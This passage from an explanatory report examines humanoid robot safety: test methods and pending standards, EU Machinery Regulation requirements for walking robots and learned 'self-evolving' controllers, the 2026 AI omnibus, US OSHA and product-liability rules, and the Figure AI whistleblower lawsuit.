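- walking over uneven ground and around obstacles
- carrying loads of different weights and sizes
- recovering after a deliberate fall

Testers would record results such as the strongest push the robot withstands and the number of falls. The group acknowledges that no one can write tests for every combination of task, floor and disturbance. No one has proved that a robot that does well in the tests will also do well at work. This limitation should be taken seriously, because some stop monitors missed far more unsafe states on a real robot than in simulation.

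The group wants the standards bodies ASTM and IEEE to develop the measurements, and ISO and IEC to turn them into safety thresholds. The measurements need to come first because a threshold depends on an agreed way of measuring. If ISO 25785-1 is published on schedule, before the test methods are ready, its first edition may have to leave the most important thresholds to the manufacturer.

### Wait for the standard, or deploy now?

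A humanoid maker can wait for the standard, due in about 2028, or rely on its own risk assessment. Some makers are not waiting, and Digit has already moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a warehouse in Georgia, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, which would be by April 2028, slightly before the standard is due.

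One argument for deploying humanoids now is that standards depend on experience. A committee that has never seen a humanoid fail at work could easily write rules for the wrong hazards. Prather and Keller's group recommends gathering more experience with humanoids around people and not blocking the technology entirely because it lacks a dedicated standard. Makers can already work from ISO 12100 and the type B standards. ISO 25785-1 excludes homes, so waiting for it would not resolve the question there.

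The main argument for waiting is that the maker has to prove the robot safe without an agreed test, and profits from concluding that it is. Two makers could choose different limits for an acceptable risk of falling, and customers would have no common measure for comparing them. The maker may also borrow only the convenient parts of existing standards, and Prather and Keller warn against using them "à la carte". For example, the force limits in ISO/TS 15066 are for arms on bases that stay upright, so meeting them does not make a falling humanoid safe. Operating records such as Agility's are still far too short to make up for the lack of an agreed test.

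China may add its own requirements. In August 2026, its industry ministry proposed formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December, the ministry announced a week of public comment on plans for compulsory national standards, including separate ones for humanoids' mechanical and electrical safety (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). These standards are only planned, so makers cannot design to them yet.

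The case for waiting depends mostly on whether the robot is behind a fence. If the fence is suitable, existing standards cover the interlocks and safety distances, so there is little reason to wait. The case is much stronger without a fence, because the safety of everyone nearby then depends on a balance controller that nobody can yet give a safety rating.

Makers can also gain much of the missing experience from fenced robots. These robots stumble, lose their radio links and drop boxes as other robots do, and their operators can count every fall. Makers cannot learn how people behave around a humanoid this way, but they could study that with a robot on a stable wheeled base.

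## How EU and US law treats these robots

A robot maker can choose which standards to follow, but in the European Union it must show that a robot meets legal safety requirements before selling it. The United States has no equivalent check for factory robots and relies on employers' legal duties and on lawsuits after an injury.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a directive from 2006. The manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, meet the safety requirements in Annex III, prepare technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity. It can then attach the CE mark, which a machine needs for sale in the EU.

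A company that builds a robot for its own factory has the same duties. The regulation exempts machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories, and exhibitors may show a non-compliant robot at a trade fair if they display a visible sign. A trial on a working production line qualifies for neither exemption. Many household appliances come under other EU laws, so the maker of a home humanoid would first have to find out whether its robot counts as such an appliance.

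If the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission was still preparing its first list for the new regulation in April 2026, according to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026). No published ISO standard covers balance, so the maker of a walking robot has to argue from the wording of Annex III that the robot complies.

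### What Annex III means for an arm and for a walking robot

The table applies six requirements to the arm in the tray cell and to a two-legged robot. The last two columns are an interpretation, because the requirements cover machines in general.

| Requirement | Arm behind a light curtain | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Faults and logic errors in the control system must not lead to hazardous situations (1.2.1) | The curtain and contactors stop the arm, whatever the policy does | An error in the balance controller can make the robot fall |
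| Power to the actuators must go off after a normal stop (1.2.4.1) | The brakes hold the arm | The robot has to sit or kneel first |
| If power stays on, the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill (1.2.4.2) | A monitor cuts the torque if the arm moves | Only a working balance controller can maintain the standstill |
| An emergency stop must not create additional risks (1.2.4.3) | A category 0 or 1 stop is suitable | Cutting power at once makes the robot fall |
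| A power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation (1.2.6) | The brakes close, and a suitable gripper keeps its hold | The robot falls unless it has reserve power |
| The machine must be stable enough not to fall (1.3.1) | Bolts hold the base to the floor | The robot cannot walk if it is bolted down |

The first requirement covers errors in the control logic as well as broken parts, so it seems to include a learned policy's wrong movements. The manufacturer does not have to prevent every such error, as long as none endangers anyone.

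Section 1.2.1 also forbids the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning. An arm meets this requirement easily if its limits are in a separate safety controller that the policy cannot alter. The control system must also log interventions and the versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. If a balance controller counts as safety software, the log must include every retrained version.

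Losing a wireless connection must not create a hazard either. The 12 interruption trials in the Siemens cell are useful evidence, but too few to prove compliance.

### Stopping without falling

The emergency-stop rule can work for legged robots because it does not require the machine to cut power. The stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary. Sitting or kneeling seems to qualify, though the manufacturer would still have to justify the time this takes.

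The regulation does not require a machine to have an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. A maker of humanoid robots could hardly rely on this exception, because a stop can at least halt the robot's arms and walking.

The rule on normal stops is harder to meet with a robot that stays standing when it stops. Its maker has to rely on the rule for operational stops, which allows power to stay on "for operational reasons". Needing power to balance is probably such a reason, although the text gives no examples.

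A separate chapter on mobile machinery exempts the travelling function from the ordinary stopping rules. A self-propelled machine must instead slow down, stop and stay in place safely under all the loads, speeds, floors and slopes that its manufacturer allows. For an arm on a wheeled base, the mobile rules cover the wheels and the ordinary stopping rules cover the arm. A humanoid uses the same legs to travel and to stay upright while its hands work, so it is unclear which rules apply if it has to stop in the middle of a task.

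The same chapter also has rules for machines that travel and work by themselves. They must stay inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both. Where relevant, they also need a remote supervisor, who may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. For a humanoid, moving to a safe state could mean kneeling. The machine must not be able to run while the supervisory function is inactive.

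The chapter in effect requires a watchdog for remote-controlled machines, which must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. A remote-controlled humanoid would have to stop without falling.

### Power failure and stability

The exception for travelling covers only the stopping rules, so a walking robot still has to meet the rules on power failure and stability. When the power fails, neither the machine's moving parts nor anything it is holding may fall. A humanoid can sit down when its battery runs low, but if a battery cable breaks, it has no time to sit and only a second power supply would keep it standing.

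The stability rule requires a machine to be anchored if its shape or installation does not make it stable enough. It does not explicitly require stability without power, so a maker could argue that active balance is sufficient. The maker would then have to show that the robot balances reliably enough, but the rule sets no numerical threshold for this.

Two general principles make Annex III less rigid. A requirement applies only where the hazard it addresses exists, so a fence that keeps people out of the fall zone could remove much of the difficulty. If an objective cannot be met with the state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

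The manufacturer must also try to eliminate hazards by design before relying on protective devices or warnings. An authority could reasonably ask why a job on a level floor needs a legged robot, when a wide wheeled base would remove most of the risk of falling.

### When an outside body has to assess the robot

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. For some products, they need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess conformity. Annex I lists these products in two parts.

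| Product | Place in Annex I | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cell or humanoid with conventional safety functions | Not listed | The manufacturer |
| Light curtain or safety PLC, sold separately | Part B | The manufacturer, if it follows listed standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
| Safety component with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, sold separately | Part A | A notified body |
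| Safety system of this kind built into a machine | Part A | A notified body, for that system only |

The European Union explains in the recitals that it treats self-evolving safety systems strictly because they are data-dependent, opaque, autonomous and connected, traits that could make harm more likely and more severe.

The Commission can add products to Part A only if it finds a serious risk and at least one further problem, such as missing standards or uncertain methods of risk assessment. Walking robots seem to have both of these problems, so the Commission could require outside assessment for all of them.

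### Does a frozen network count as "self-evolving"?

Robot makers often freeze a network before delivery, so its weights change only when someone installs an update. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so people disagree about whether a frozen network needs assessment by a notified body.

On a narrow reading of the EU Machinery Regulation, a frozen network is not "self-evolving", because it does not change by itself. The recitals exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving" from mandatory third-party assessment. Annex III also refers to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, which suggests changes after sale.

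The broad reading is based on how the behaviour came about. A frozen network acquired its behaviour by learning, and it is just as opaque and dependent on data as one that keeps learning. The recitals add that the excluded software is "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which describes the reset logic in a safety PLC much better than a trained network.

The narrow reading is closer to the rule's wording, but the broad one better fits the reasons for the rule. The testing company Intertek (2025) warns that the term covers much more than many technologists might assume. Such companies would gain business from a broad reading, but a maker who plans for the narrow one risks having to arrange an assessment late in development.

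Industry groups want the meaning of these two Part A entries settled, and the *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions* lists it among its main concerns. IBF Solutions reports that the uncertainty is likely to affect how manufacturers choose their system architecture and design their software.

The meaning of "self-evolving" matters most for systems built into a robot. A person detector sold separately is in Part B even if it does not count as self-evolving. Its maker would probably need a notified body, because no finished standard covers all the requirements for a neural network that detects people. A humanoid maker that builds a detector into its own robot does not sell it as a separate component, so whether the maker needs a notified body depends on whether the detector counts as self-evolving.

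The Commission's guide to the regulation should help, although it will not be legally binding. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) assigned the chapter on AI safety functions to a subgroup of 41 members, with three drafting teams due to deliver their texts by 12 January 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group of member states and industry approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026. These chapters cover cybersecurity and control systems, seat restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines.

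In October, the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. As of 11 November, ten weeks before the regulation was due to apply, makers of walking robots therefore had no official guidance on these topics, the two that matter most to them.

### What this means for learned controllers

The consequences for learned controllers are an inference from the text, because the Commission has not settled its meaning.

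On either reading, the manufacturer should be able to use and retrain the arm policy in the tray cell without assessment by a notified body, because the policy is outside the safety function.

The policy might still have to meet extra requirements, because Annex III applies the term "self-evolving" to whole control systems, not just safety functions. If the term is read broadly, the control system would have to keep the arm within its "defined task and movement space" and let someone correct the machine at any time. Position limits can keep the arm within the space, but they can't keep it to the task, which is hard even to define for a policy that accepts any written instruction.

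A learned balance controller may well need assessment by a notified body. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. If the protective measure is for the robot to stop and stay standing, the balance controller performs part of it. On the broad reading, Part A would then cover the controller even if it is frozen.

The manufacturer could object that balancing is an ordinary function and that the safety function ends with the stop command. This argument is weak if the robot could fall on someone, because the stop command would not protect them from the fall. It is much stronger if a fence keeps people out of the fall zone.

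Customers who retrain a robot may also take on legal duties. A change counts as a "substantial modification" if all of these conditions hold:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

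Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment. A factory that retrains the policy of an arm behind an unchanged light curtain probably doesn't need a new assessment. A customer who retrains a humanoid's walking policy could need one if the robot then requires extra measures against falling.

Planned updates are not substantial modifications, but the manufacturer's original risk assessment has to cover them, which is difficult when the update is a network that has not been trained yet.

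### The AI Act and the 2026 omnibus

The EU also has a general law on AI, the AI Act, with strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. These requirements were due to apply directly to certain AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI omnibus, changed this in July 2026, before they took effect.

Machinery will now have its own requirements for high-risk AI. The Commission must add them to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by the EU's legislators. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), they must cover areas including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until AI standards for machinery are available, manufacturers may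 use standards written for the AI Act.

The omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which now covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people or property. The explanatory text excludes AI used only for automation or convenience from the first group. A policy controlling an arm behind a light curtain therefore seems to fall outside the definition, while the balance controller of an unfenced humanoid seems to fall within it because its failure endangers people.

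An AI system may not be high-risk merely because it is a safety component. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the product also had to be one that needs third-party assessment. The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" may therefore affect whether the new AI requirements apply to a balance controller.

Supporters of the change want to avoid duplicate work. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explainer from a French occupational safety body, notes that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for an AI component and the whole machine. The industry groups had also feared that authorities would interpret overlapping laws differently.

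Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues against the change on the grounds that AI increasingly replaces mechanical safeguards and human judgement, and that workers can be killed if it fails. It treats robust requirements as necessary rather than as an administrative burden. It also argues that investigators must be able to trace failures and that people must be able to oversee the AI effectively.

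How far the change weakens protection depends on the delegated acts, which the omnibus requires to give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. They should apply no later than the AI Act's own rules would have, because the omnibus also postponed those rules for AI in other regulated products to August 2028. The Machinery Regulation will still apply for about 18 months without the new AI requirements.

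Workers may permanently lose some protection. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, but this duty is not among the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect, which cover the AI system and its manufacturer's duties. Other workplace laws still apply, and member states may set their own rules to protect people who use machinery.

### The United States: employers, standards and lawsuits

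No US federal agency checks whether a factory robot moves safely before it goes on sale. OSHA regulates the employer who uses the robot, not the company that makes it.

OSHA has no binding standard specifically for robots. It applies general rules, such as those on machine guarding and isolating energy during maintenance. The energy rule covers stored energy as well as electricity, so maintenance staff would have to lower or support a standing humanoid before working on it. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 also has a *general duty clause*, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury.

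Consensus standards such as R15.06 are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. OSHA can still use them as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and has a practical way to reduce it. There is no such standard for a humanoid's balance, but a fall could count as a recognised hazard. A manufacturer's warning that the robot drops when power goes off would be good evidence of this.

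OSHA does not usually cover homes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek the recall of a dangerous home robot, but it does not normally approve products before sale.

Product liability also gives manufacturers a reason to make robots safe. It is mostly state law, so the details vary. An injured worker usually receives workers' compensation and cannot sue the employer for negligence, but may sue the robot's manufacturer or the integrator over a defective design or missing warnings. In many states, the worker has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For a humanoid, that design might use a wheeled base or lower the robot in a controlled way before cutting power.

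This approach could work well for robots with learned policies, because the worker would not have to find the fault in the network's weights. It could be enough to show that the robot lacked a reasonable safeguard. Following a standard helps the manufacturer's defence but does not usually decide the case.

One weakness of lawsuits is that they normally come after somebody is hurt. They also depend on evidence of what the robot did, and no general US rule requires factory robots to keep the kind of safety logs that the EU will require.

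### The Figure AI lawsuit

When no outside body checks a robot before sale, safety depends heavily on the manufacturer's own safety staff. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), the complaint accuses Figure of dismissing several safety concerns and proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

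Gruendel's lawyers say that Figure fired him in September 2025, days after his most direct written safety complaints, as OODA Loop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* reports. The main allegations are:

- **Force.** Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull (Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*). Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog account of the complaint, adds that the Figure 02 robot allegedly produced more than enough force for this in tests.
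- **The safety plan.** Gruendel says he presented a safety plan to two potential investors, who then put money into the company, and that the plan was later changed. This account comes from a news item on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

Figure denies the allegations and has said it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. These accounts date from the days after the filing, before a court had tested either side's claims.

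The alleged force is not unusual for an industrial arm, but factories fence such arms off. The allegation is serious because, according to Kalil's account of the complaint, Figure was rushing to put its robots into homes, where they would not be fenced off.

The case is about Gruendel's dismissal, so the court may never have to decide whether the robots were safe enough. An employee who reports a danger can generally win a retaliation case by showing that they reasonably believed the employer was breaking the law, even if they were wrong. A win for either side would therefore not establish whether Figure's robots are safe or how much force a humanoid may use near people.
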